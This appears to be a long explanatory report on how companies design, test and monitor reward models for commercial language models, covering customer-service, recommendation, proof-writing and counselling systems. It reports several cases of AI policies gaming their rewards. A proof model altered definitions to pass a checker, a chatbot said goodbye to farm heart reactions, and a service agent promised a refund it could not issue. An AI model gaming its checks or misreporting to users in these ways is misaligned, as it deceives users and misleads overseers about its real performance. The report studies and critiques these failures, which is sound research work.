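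A detailed rubric doesn't remove the problem either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained with a rubric-based judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the model's answers, they gained 5.5 points for coverage but lost 28.1 points on criteria from physicians. The loss was only 8.2 points when the rater came from the same model family as the training judge, so a team that relied on a related judge would have missed most of the damage.

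### From checking answers to checking actions

Meituan designed its next reasoning model more for agents, which use tools over many steps. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated environments in more than 20 domains, with working tools and databases. Each task comes with a description, a user profile and a rubric. The rubric must accept any sequence of actions that completes the task and reject incomplete ones. The team tests it repeatedly for consistency before use.

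This makes some hard-to-judge conversations easier to score. If an agent says it has ordered the 100-watt charger, a program can look for the order in the simulated database. However, the check is reliable only if the simulation is accurate. If two tables in the database disagree, a correct action can fail and the policy is penalized. The team therefore adds a tool to an environment only when everything the tool depends on is already in place.

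When the policy's progress stalled, the team also had it judge its own attempts. The team had noticed that even advanced reasoning models often can't tell whether their own work is correct without a known answer, which agrees with the Libra results. A model that grades itself could learn to earn easy rewards without improving, so the team tied the influence of this extra training to the quality of the attempts. It reports that the policy learned faster and performed better as a result.

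### Commercial goals or the kind of task?

Some frontier developers use similar designs. Zhou and colleagues describe reasoning models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and ByteDance's Seed team as relying mainly on rules or reference answers. They add that developers often combine such checks with reward models trained on human preferences, and they cite Seed's work as a precedent for using a reasoning model to compare answers with references. This is a second-hand account of three Chinese developers, so it is weak evidence of current practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

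At Shopee, the form of the reward depends much more on the task than on the business, and shopping tasks mostly get the same forms of reward as general ones. Brand-name extraction and mathematics problems both get fixed checks, and the same judge scores open questions about products and other open questions.

Commercial goals have more influence on which tasks a company trains for and how much it can spend. Shopee merged a general reasoning model with its older shopping model because training a specialised model with long reasoning would have far exceeded its computing capacity. Meituan built LongCat-2.0 with an emphasis on coding, agents and low running costs. A model that handles coding and agent tasks could reduce the company's own software and operating expenses, and software can also often check the results.

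The business also influences what counts as the right answer. One of Shopee's training tasks is to predict a shopper's next purchase. A fixed check can score the prediction unambiguously and with little compute, but it doesn't measure whether the purchase served the buyer.

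## Keeping the reward within a spending limit

A service agent rewarded only for satisfied customers can learn to compensate everyone who complains. Meituan's researchers call it a "false success" when an agent resolves a complaint through unnecessary compensation or a needlessly long conversation. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, from February 2026, describes InteractCS-RL, their method for limiting compensation. The researchers trained an agent to handle complaints about late, damaged, missing or cold food while giving vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

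The agent's instructions tell it to pose as a human employee. It can issue at most one voucher per conversation, and it can't give refunds or send a new meal. The instructions add that compensation is "NOT mandatory for any user".

### Putting a price on vouchers

The goal is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ δ

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected cost and δ is the limit. Issuing a voucher counts as a cost of 1, so the average cost is the share of conversations with a voucher, and δ is 0.30. The formula doesn't include the voucher's value, so the method limits how often the agent issues vouchers but not how much they are worth.

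Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the team moved the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − δ)

Training changes the policy to raise this quantity, while a separate rule adjusts the multiplier λ. The multiplier works like a price on vouchers. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a formal framework for service agents, calls it a shadow price.

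Each of the agent's turns then earns:

reward = satisfaction + conduct − λ × (1 if the turn issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

- **Satisfaction:** A language model plays the customer and rates the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The team rescales this rating and credits it to every turn.
- **Conduct:** A judge scores each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether it suits the customer's temperament, suits the stage of the conversation, is concise and truthful, and follows the business rules.
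- **Cost:** The penalty applies only to the turn that issues the voucher. An earlier turn that offers one goes unpenalised.

As in GRPO, the system then compares these rewards with their average. Suppose λ is 0.50 and conduct is the same with or without a voucher. If a voucher would raise rescaled satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain of 0.3 is less than the penalty, and training discourages giving the voucher. If it would raise satisfaction from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain of 0.6 is more than the penalty, and training encourages giving it. The agent therefore learns to give vouchers where they raise satisfaction most.

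### Adjusting the penalty

A penalty that is too low lets the agent overspend, and one that is too high makes it refuse too often. At Pinterest, engineers chose the reward's weights themselves and saw the effect on revenue in live tests. Meituan's team used a controller instead, borrowing a method from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. After each batch, it updates the penalty:

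new λ = λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all errors so far) + K_D × (change in e)

The error, e, is the actual voucher rate minus the limit. The three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, set how strongly the controller responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change in the excess. The penalty starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 5.

Suppose the penalty is 0.50, the limit is 30%, and the voucher rate in the first three batches was 35%, 35% and 40%. The current error is 0.10, the errors add up to 0.20, and the latest change is 0.05. With illustrative gains of 1, 0.25 and 1, the update is:

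new λ = 0.50 + 1 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.70

If the rate then settled at exactly 30%, the sum of errors would still be 0.20. The penalty would keep rising by 0.05 per update until the rate had stayed below the limit long enough to cancel the earlier excess.

The team plotted training runs with two limits, and the controller responded to each. With a limit of 30%, the penalty spiked once and then stayed low as the voucher rate settled at about 28%. With a limit of 20%, the voucher rate began to climb again around step 60, and a second spike in the penalty brought it back down.

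### Results with simulated customers

The team built its simulated customers from 43 personality profiles that a language model had extracted from real service conversations. Each customer has a demand, such as a full refund or an acknowledgement. The hard cases have more uncooperative customers, most of whom insist on a full refund. In the easy cases, customers accept any form of compensation or mainly want to give feedback.

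| Model | Satisfaction, hard | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Vouchers, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% | 2.32 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, untrained | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
| Same model, trained to imitate service conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| Same model, trained with InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |
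| 7-billion-parameter model, trained with InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |

The larger trained model had the highest satisfaction score and stayed within the limit in both settings, though 3.05 is only middling on a five-point scale. The smaller model went over the limit in both settings. It did so by about two conversations out of 240 in the hard cases, which could easily be chance, but by 11 in the easy cases.

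GPT-4.1 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash gave far more vouchers, but the comparison is uneven. The agent is told to balance satisfaction against cost but isn't told about the 30% limit, and a model handling one conversation has no access to its average across hundreds. Neither model had been trained with these simulated customers, either. In the easy cases, the 14-billion-parameter model was already just under the limit before training, so training mainly improved satisfaction.

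Training that model to imitate service conversations raised its voucher rate. The researchers argue that this copies staff's habit of conceding too early along with their better habits.

### What the cost term contributed

To test the cost term, the team trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with different penalties.

| Penalty | Satisfaction | Voucher rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 38.8% |
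| Fixed | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Adjusted by a simpler rule | not stated | 34.5% |
| Adjusted by the full controller | 2.74 | 30.8% |

Training without a cost term cut the voucher rate from 77.5% to 38.8%. The full controller lowered it by another 8 points, to 30.8%, which was still just above the limit. Most of the reduction therefore came from other parts of the training, perhaps because the conduct judge penalizes vouchers given too early.

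The fixed penalty made the agent too sparing, and satisfaction fell. But the team reports results for only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might have brought the rate close to 30%. The experiment is better evidence that the controller saves engineers from having to find a suitable penalty than that a changing penalty is better in itself.

The agent without a cost term gave more vouchers than the one with the full controller, but its customers were less satisfied. LongCat-Flash gave vouchers to almost everyone and scored only 2.18 on satisfaction. Vouchers therefore don't seem to raise satisfaction much in this simulation. One reason is that most customers in the hard cases want a full refund, and the profile for those customers has them reject coupons. An agent can give fewer vouchers in such a test without losing much satisfaction. The result is weak evidence about real customers who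 would welcome a voucher.

### Satisfaction without a real customer

During training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B plays the customer, supplies the satisfaction reward and judges conduct. For the test, the team switched to DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer but kept the same simulator design, with the same kinds of personality and demand. Changing the model reduces the risk that the agent has merely learned one model's quirks, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the design. If the simulated customers are too easily soothed by a polite refusal, the agent can learn to exploit that in training and score well for it in the test.

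The training did improve performance on some other tasks. On τ²-bench, a public benchmark with simulated customers, the larger model's success rate rose from 16% to 28% on airline tasks and from 44.7% to 47.4% on retail tasks. For these tasks, the benchmark checks whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information and left the database in the right state, so a pleasant manner isn't enough to pass. It doesn't test whether the agent compensates the right people.

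The satisfaction and conduct scores can miss promises that the agent has no power to keep. In one of the team's published examples, a customer complains about dry food, refuses to send photographs and demands a refund. The trained 7-billion-parameter agent replies, "I will initiate the refund process immediately," which it cannot do. The simulated customer reluctantly accepts and gives a satisfaction score of 2. The evaluation judge gives the conversation full marks for logic, although its rubric withholds a mark for refund promises.

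The cost term counts only vouchers, so a false promise of a refund doesn't add to it. The conduct score is meant to discourage such promises, but it works only if the judge detects them. Alibaba's travel service Fliggy adds fixed checks for the same purpose. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that negotiates prices and is banned from over-promising. Its reward combines a preference-trained reward model, a judge, and rules that mostly search the text for patterns.

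A real customer would eventually notice that no refund had arrived and might get in touch again, which live studies can measure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer-service chats on Taobao from August 2024. Customers contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days after 43% of chats. They rated only 17% of the chats, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. Letting a supervised AI agent handle standard requests shortened chats and had little effect on repeat contacts, but substantially lowered the ratings of those chats. Meituan's team reports no live test of InteractCS-RL, so outsiders cannot tell how its simulated scores relate to figures like these.

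Another Meituan team has rejected customer satisfaction as a training reward altogether. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a service agent for Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery business in the Gulf, Brazil and Hong Kong. The team points out that most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be rating a late courier, the refund policy or the food instead of the agent. Nobody can collect a real rating for a simulated decision, either. A simulator like the one in InteractCS-RL can generate the missing ratings, but they may not be accurate.

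### What an individual customer is owed

Meeting a limit on the average rate doesn't show whether the right customers were compensated. Suppose 100 people complain and 50 of them are entitled to a voucher. With a 30% limit, at least 20 of those 50 get nothing. If only ten are entitled to one, the agent could refuse all ten, give vouchers to 20 other people and still meet the limit. The paper gives no basis for choosing 30%.

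The reward also steers vouchers towards customers whose satisfaction will rise most. A customer who would be furious without a voucher may therefore get one ahead of a patient customer with an equally good claim. The conduct rules partly counter this by requiring the agent to refuse unreasonable demands from hostile customers and to base its decisions on evidence. But the satisfaction gain still has to outweigh the penalty, however strong the claim is.

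The business-rule part of the conduct score mostly penalizes generosity. The judge gives zero if the agent offers a voucher before gathering enough information, admits fault without conclusive evidence or tries to give a second voucher. It has no such rule for refusing compensation that is clearly due, though it can mark the agent down under another principle for repeating apologies when the facts already call for a solution. If that principle has a weight of 0.25, the agent loses at most 0.25 on that turn, which is half the deduction for giving a voucher when λ is 0.50.

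Preference training had barely improved WOWService's handling of unpaid compensation, so Meituan already had reason to worry about this kind of error. A penalty on every voucher could make the problem worse.

InteractCS-RL reports only the overall voucher rate, so a reader can't tell whether the training made the agent better at judging who should get a voucher or just less likely to give one. Its simulator assigns each case a compensation eligibility, an order value and a complaint history, so the paper could have reported how many eligible and how many ineligible customers received a voucher.

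The overall rate isn't guaranteed after training either, because the controller adjusts the penalty only while the model is learning. Once the agent is in use, its voucher rate will depend on who complains and why. If a storm delays thousands of meals, an agent that follows the evidence should give vouchers more often than usual, while one that has only learned to give few vouchers will reject more valid claims.

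### The case for a limit

Meituan's strongest defence of the limit is that these vouchers may be goodwill gestures. If no customer has a right to one, the limit doesn't withhold anything owed, and the company can reasonably decide how much to spend on them. The instruction that compensation isn't mandatory fits this view. But the conduct rules refer to cases where compensation is "warranted", and the instructions make vouchers the only financial compensation the agent can offer in the simulation, even to a customer with a justified complaint.

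Unlimited concessions also harm customers with genuine claims, because money spent on false claims isn't available for theirs. An agent that pays almost everyone also gives people a reason to complain about good meals. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) studies a related problem through interviews with merchants and platform workers. Platforms settle many refund claims automatically but send riskier ones to staff, including claims from accounts with an unusual number of refunds. One worker mentioned a threshold of 20 yuan for claims in which the customer keeps the product.

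Human agents also work within limits. Wang and colleagues report that Taobao's service workers followed decision trees that set out recommended actions for common problems. It would be odd to give an AI agent more freedom to spend than the people it works beside. But a threshold or a decision tree applies to the facts of one claim, so a supervisor can check whether a worker followed it, whereas nobody can check a single refusal against a 30% average because the average covers many claims.

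### Other ways to set the limit

An average limit makes more sense when nobody has a claim to the money. Kuaishou gives users virtual coins for watching advertisements, and Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints*, describe a model that decides how many. The company wants as much revenue as possible while total revenue divided by total incentive cost stays above a minimum, τ. Adding a multiplier λ′ and rearranging gives a simple score for each decision:

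score = revenue − λ × cost, where λ = λ′τ / (1 + λ′)

If the company requires 2 yuan of revenue for each yuan spent and λ′ is 1, then λ is also 1. An incentive that costs 1 yuan and brings in 1.5 yuan scores 0.5. It is worth giving even though its return is below the minimum, as long as other incentives raise the average to 2. Applying the limit to the average is fair for coin rewards, because giving one viewer more coins doesn't wrong another, but it is harder to justify when compensating a customer for a spilled dinner, since that customer cares little about the average.

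Kuaishou's model also takes λ as an input. The team trained it across a range of values, so the company can tighten or loosen the limit without retraining, while Meituan's published method would need another training run for each new limit. In tests on company data and in a synthetic environment, Chen and colleagues report higher long-term revenue and retention, and far fewer breaches of the limit, than with competing methods.

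Keeta's approach comes closer to accounting for what each customer is owed. Jiang and colleagues train an agent on corrected versions of its own mistakes, without a numerical reward, and test it on 559 simulated cases built from the current service policy. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, avoid prohibited ones and leave the order in the right final state. It fails if it promises compensation that the policy doesn't allow or reports an action that never happened. The second rule would have caught the false refund promise if the agent had claimed the refund was already under way.

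The latest version passed 94.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace. In live use, overall satisfaction was similar for the two, but Keeta's agent was 3.29 percentage points behind on refunds and compensation, a gap that is based on few ratings and may be noise. The 70.5% saving that the team reports for a full replacement comes from running a cheaper model, not from paying customers less. Passing the test shows only that the agent followed Keeta's policy, which may itself be stingy.

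Meituan could combine the two approaches. *Proactive Service Agents* separates budgets, which limit the total over time, from rules that every action must satisfy. In a complaint service, paying the compensation due under the policy could be such a rule, and the budget could cover only goodwill vouchers. The agent would then have to pay valid claims even in a week when the company had made many mistakes. Meituan would lose some control over total spending, because compensation would rise whenever its deliveries got worse.

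## Testing a reward model and catching its exploitation

Meituan's voucher agent promised a refund it couldn't give, and the evaluation judge still gave the conversation full marks for logic. To catch errors like this early, a team has to test the reward as well as the policy. It can start with tests on saved answers, which take few resources, then do a trial training run, and finally test with real users.

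### Agreement with people

A team usually starts by keeping some human labels out of the reward model's training data and measuring how often the model agrees with them. This quickly exposes a poor model. But accuracy can be misleading when nearly all the labels are positive, as with Meituan's service judge, which approved too many answers. The test also covers only existing answers. Once policy training begins, the policy writes new kinds of answers, and it writes more of whatever the reward model overrates.

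*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that researchers at Sword Health, a digital healthcare company, trained on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. After a policy learned to exploit the model, they added about 15,000 preference pairs to the original 30,000 or so to correct the faults. Accuracy on the test labels rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different behaviours.

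A judge that compares two answers should also be tested for order bias, because it may favour whichever answer comes first. The team can show it each pair in both orders and count a choice as correct only if it picks the better answer both times, as Sun and colleagues did for E-GenRM. A judge that always picks the first answer would score about 50% if each pair were shown once in random order, but 0% under this rule. A scalar model doesn't need this test because it scores each answer separately.

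Reversing the order of two replies doesn't expose a bias towards a feature of the replies themselves, such as length or flattery. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Suppose one reply has a quality of 6 and no bias, while another has a quality of 5 and gains 2 points for padding. Without noise, the worse reply will win 7 to 6 in both orders.

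### Scoring qualities separately

A single accuracy figure can hide that a reward model recognises harmful answers but not wrong ones. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that tests harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. Most of the 13 researchers are at Northeastern University in Shenyang, some of them also at NiuTrans Research, and one works at Meituan.

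MRMBench uses a scalar model's representation, the long list of internal numbers from which the model computes its final score, rather than the score itself. The researchers freeze the reward model and train a small classifier to predict a quality of the answer, such as whether it is harmful, from the representation. They test the classifier on about 1,000 unseen answers for each quality. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per quality, and the hard version adds one in between, such as "minorly harmful".

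No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the strongest, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. On the hard version, it scored 87.3% for harmlessness but only 51.5% for correctness, which would be a serious weakness in a shopping assistant. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, but these scores mean little because the models' classifiers probably always chose the more common label.

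To test whether the benchmark predicts training results, the researchers trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs each and used each model to train a policy. For every quality, accuracy on the hard version had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But the ten reward models came from only two Llama models and one collection of preference data, so the correlation may partly reflect the benefit of more data.

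The team also used the representations to decide when to trust a reward. During training, they skipped answers whose representations were far from every group they had identified for the six qualities. In one run, this produced a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random.

A good MRMBench result shows that the representation contains information about a quality, but the final score may still not reflect it. A company also has to add tests for its own concerns, such as whether a customer deserved compensation, which none of the six qualities covers.

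### A trial training run

In a trial run, the team trains a policy with the reward and tracks a separate measure of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists warning signs: the reward rises while the win rate stalls or falls, answers keep getting longer, their wording becomes less varied, or the policy drifts far from its starting point. It also recommends reading the answers that earn the highest rewards.

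The guide advises stopping when the reward keeps rising but the win rate has stalled for at least 200 steps. This can be too late. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling policy for 200 steps in total, and by the end its score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, had fallen from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 while the reward was still rising.

The separate measure also has to differ enough from the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in which about 90% of the rubric's weight went to including particular content. The trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, but a verifier using the rubric preferred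 the trained policy on 85.8%, so a team that checked progress only with the rubric would have concluded that training had clearly succeeded.

Reward models can exploit their own training in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a generative reward model partly by rewarding critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critique, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

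### The live test

An A/B test is the best evidence of how a new system affects users, but it measures only what the company records while the test runs. The Alibaba tests described in earlier sections, including the one for E-GenRM, lasted from four days to three weeks. That is too short to detect a slow loss of trust or much of buyers' later regret.

A policy that exploits its reward model can also do very well in an A/B test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The team then trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

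| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The policy with the highest weight was the best when judged by hearts alone. But users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, and the researchers found by examining the replies that the policy had learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model, not from users. Hearts were also rare, so the 28% increase amounted to only 28 more per 100,000 replies.

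Han and colleagues saw no visible hacking in the policy with a weight of 0.1. But both policies trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the policy trained without that reward, so the 0.1 policy may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the company treats a 0.1% change in time spent in its app as statistically significant. The company's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a reward model with rewards taken directly from users' behaviour, which the team considers harder to exploit. On the main Kuaishou feed, the behaviour-based rewards increased time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. But they increased likes by only 2.4%, compared with 6.6% for the reward model. Even with such precise measurements, the test couldn't establish whether time in the app or likes are the better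 sign of a satisfied viewer.

Companies can't randomise everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pricing system on Tmall whose developers couldn't randomly charge customers different prices, so they compared changes in results for the products it priced with changes for similar products. This comparison is reliable only if both sets of products would have followed the same trend without the system.

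### A loophole in a proof checker

Policies can exploit fixed checks as well as learned rewards. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a formal language that software can check. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training proofs that passed the checks jumped. The team found the jump suspicious and traced it to weaknesses in the open-source evaluation software.

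The software checked that the proof compiled and that the target theorem still matched the original. It didn't protect the definitions and commands around the theorem, so the model could change them and pass without a valid proof. Meituan wrote a program that analyses the structure of the whole proof and strictly checks it against the original problem. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

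| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| New structural check also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Of the 999 proofs that passed the old checks, 713 failed the new one. The model trained with the repaired reward had fewer apparent successes, 702, but 499 of them were valid, 213 more than before. The other 203 still failed the new check. The team had restarted training from around the point where the jump began, so the policy may already have learned some of the exploits.

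A 50-step trial run would have missed this exploit. A test on new problems with the same software would also have missed it, because the model could have passed those in the same way. Other teams that relied on the software may have published inflated scores. Meituan has released its stricter checker.

The phone maker Xiaomi searched for loopholes more actively while developing *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its team had an AI agent look for ways to earn the reward in coding tasks without doing the intended work, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. The agent found many loopholes that the team hadn't seen during training, though a more capable policy might still find others.

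### Recommendations that stop depending on the user

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards for a language model that predicts which product a person will choose next. The researchers are from Taobao and Tmall and the National University of Singapore. The table shows how often the right product appeared among the model's top ten predictions on Amazon data for industrial and scientific goods.

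| Reward | What earns a higher reward | Right product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Naming the exact product | 17.05% |
| Rule-based with ranking | The same, with larger penalties for wrong products the model ranks highly | 17.07% |
| Semantic | Naming a product with a similar meaning | 5.87% |
| Collaborative | Naming a product that a conventional recommender scores highly for this user | 8.89% |

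The semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising during training while the recommendations became less accurate. Both give credit for wrong products, which provides more feedback but also lets the policy earn rewards without finding the right one. The rule-based reward tracked ranking quality much better, partly because the reward and the accuracy measure both depend on naming the exact next product. The experiment can't show whether that product was the best one to recommend.

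Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for the part of the collaborative reward that causes trouble. Their study, from the University of California San Diego, Google and other institutions, appeared in November 2026. They split each score into two parts:

score = product's average score across users + this user's difference from that average

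Suppose a popular shampoo has an average score of 4 and scores 5 for a particular user, while a specialist hair oil averages 1 and scores 3. The full reward favours the shampoo by 5 to 3. Subtracting each product's average makes the reward favour the oil by 2 to 1, because the oil suits this user unusually well. GRPO cancels a bonus shared by all the products it compares for one user, but not a bonus that belongs to a single product, so it doesn't remove these averages by itself.

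The researchers trained policies on the full score and on each part separately. The table shows the number of different products each policy ranked first across all test users. In brackets is the share of users whose next product appeared in the top ten.

| Training reward | Beauty products | Sports products |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 (8.51%) | 840 (4.73%) |
| Full collaborative score | 837 (8.43%) | 169 (4.18%) |
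| Product average only | 32 (3.18%) | 15 (3.06%) |
| Difference from average only | 1,830 (8.13%) | 699 (4.33%) |
| Difference, adjusted for each product's spread of scores | 1,915 (8.18%) | 1,652 (4.64%) |

Training on the product averages alone left almost everyone with the same few recommendations. But the recommender that supplied the scores put 3,407 different products first when it ranked the beauty products itself. Training with random rewards left the model's number of different top recommendations almost unchanged at 1,313, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the narrowing.

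With the full score, overall accuracy for beauty products hardly fell, so a team that watched only that figure would have missed that the policy was doing worse for people with less common tastes. For users whose next product was of middling popularity, accuracy fell by between 9% and 56% in the researchers' four test settings.

Li and colleagues call the product average only "a contributor" to the narrowing, despite their study's title, and their experiments don't measure how much of the narrowing it causes. But removing more of the average always produced a wider range of products. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends as the main defence against reward hacking, made almost no difference. All the tests used past Amazon data, so the effect on live shoppers is unknown.

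### Penalties that change during training

Li and colleagues could correct the reward in advance because they knew which part to remove. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, looks for new problems while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty to the list each time. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the list:

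reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

An answer that scores 3.0 but triggers two penalties ends up with 2.0, less than an answer that scores 2.4 and triggers none. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

In the counselling experiment, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose to about 60% without penalties. With Dynalize, the share grew similarly until the system penalized that opening. The final MindEval score was 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without penalties. In a creative-writing experiment, the corresponding benchmark scores were 60.5 and 54.8. Both Dynalize policies still finished slightly below their peaks, so the method may delay the decline without preventing it.

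The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and judged the main MindEval results, which could have favoured Dynalize. But the gap was slightly larger when Kimi-K3 was the judge, at 4.06 to 3.54. The largest gain was on a part of MindEval that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, which many of the penalties target directly. The method can't catch a behaviour before it appears. Once every answer to a request shows the behaviour, the deduction cancels out when GRPO compares those answers, so it no longer discourages the behaviour.

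Other methods change the rubric instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one that repairs a rubric's weaknesses before training and another, Rubric Dropout, that randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the policy doesn't keep training on the same rubric.

Sword Health is arguably an applied lab, but it doesn't report using Dynalize with patients. No marketplace, delivery company or content platform appears to have published a penalty list that updates itself during training. Meituan's customer-service staff do part of this work by hand between rounds of training, while ByteDance used a fixed set of penalties for OlaMind.

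The closest automatic equivalent comes from Tencent's WeChat and Tsinghua University. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a model that reads a set of the policy's answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria to distinguish them. The team retrains this model on new answers as the policy changes. One reward is highest for criteria that about half the answers meet and zero for those that all or none meet. To discourage irrelevant distinctions, the team adds a second reward for criteria that correctly rank a separate set of answers whose order is known.

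DynamicRubric aims to keep the reward informative as answers become more alike, not to find exploits. The model would be unlikely to write a criterion against a fault that had spread to every answer. WeChat now uses a policy trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in its search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In an A/B test, the new policy increased total searches, time spent and positive user actions, but the company withheld the figures. The rise in searches is hard to interpret, because people may search more when they like the answers or when the first answer didn't help.

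## Building a reward model for public release

A company that publishes a reward model can't see most of the products that will use it. It therefore evaluates the model mainly on public benchmarks, rather than on users as it could with a model for its own service. Kunlun's Skywork unit has published two generations of general reward models in this way. Teams at Xiaohongshu and Kuaishou have helped produce benchmarks, preference data and judges for Chinese text and for images and video.

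### Skywork's 80,000 pairs

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that a small, well-chosen set of preference pairs could train a better reward model than a much larger set could. They used only public datasets, starting with about 378,000 pairs. About 93% of these came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models write both the requests and the responses, and an older reward model called ArmoRM scores the responses.

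The team cut the collection down with these rules:

- **Score:** For each Magpie pair, the team averaged ArmoRM's scores for the two responses. It kept the top 30% of mathematics pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else.
- **Source model:** ArmoRM often rated responses from the smallest Llama model above those from larger ones. The team treated this as a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the smallest model's scores and 0.05 from those of an older 70-billion-parameter model. It didn't look for the best values.
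- **Safety:** In pairs from a dataset called WildGuardMix, refusal wins if the request is harmful and compliance wins if it is harmless. The team kept only requests designed to trick a model, and only those that an earlier version of its reward model already judged correctly. Using all of them had harmed the model's general judgement more than it helped safety.

The safety rule removes the pairs from which the model could learn the most about safety, so the rule favours general performance over the hardest safety cases.

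The final collection has 81,973 pairs. ArmoRM labelled 73% of them, people labelled 17%, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. A reward model trained on this data therefore learns mostly from another reward model's labels.

The table shows scores on RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 items.

| Training data | 8-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
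| An earlier public mixture of 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's 378,000 pairs before filtering | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's final 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Choosing different source datasets raised the scores by 4.9 and 4.5 points, while filtering added only 0.7 and 1.2. But filtering let the team discard almost four-fifths of the data without losing accuracy. The team tried seven alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss, and none scored higher. In October 2024, Skywork's models held first and seventh place on the RewardBench leaderboard.

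### Overlap with the benchmark

While Skywork's team was writing its paper, RewardBench's maintainers warned that about 5,000 requests in one of the Magpie datasets might overlap with the test. They suspected that the Llama model used to generate that dataset had been trained on the test requests and reproduced them. Skywork could therefore have included test requests in its training data without taking them directly from the benchmark.

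The team ran the maintainers' script, which looks for matching sequences of words, and published a corrected version of the data with about 77,000 pairs.

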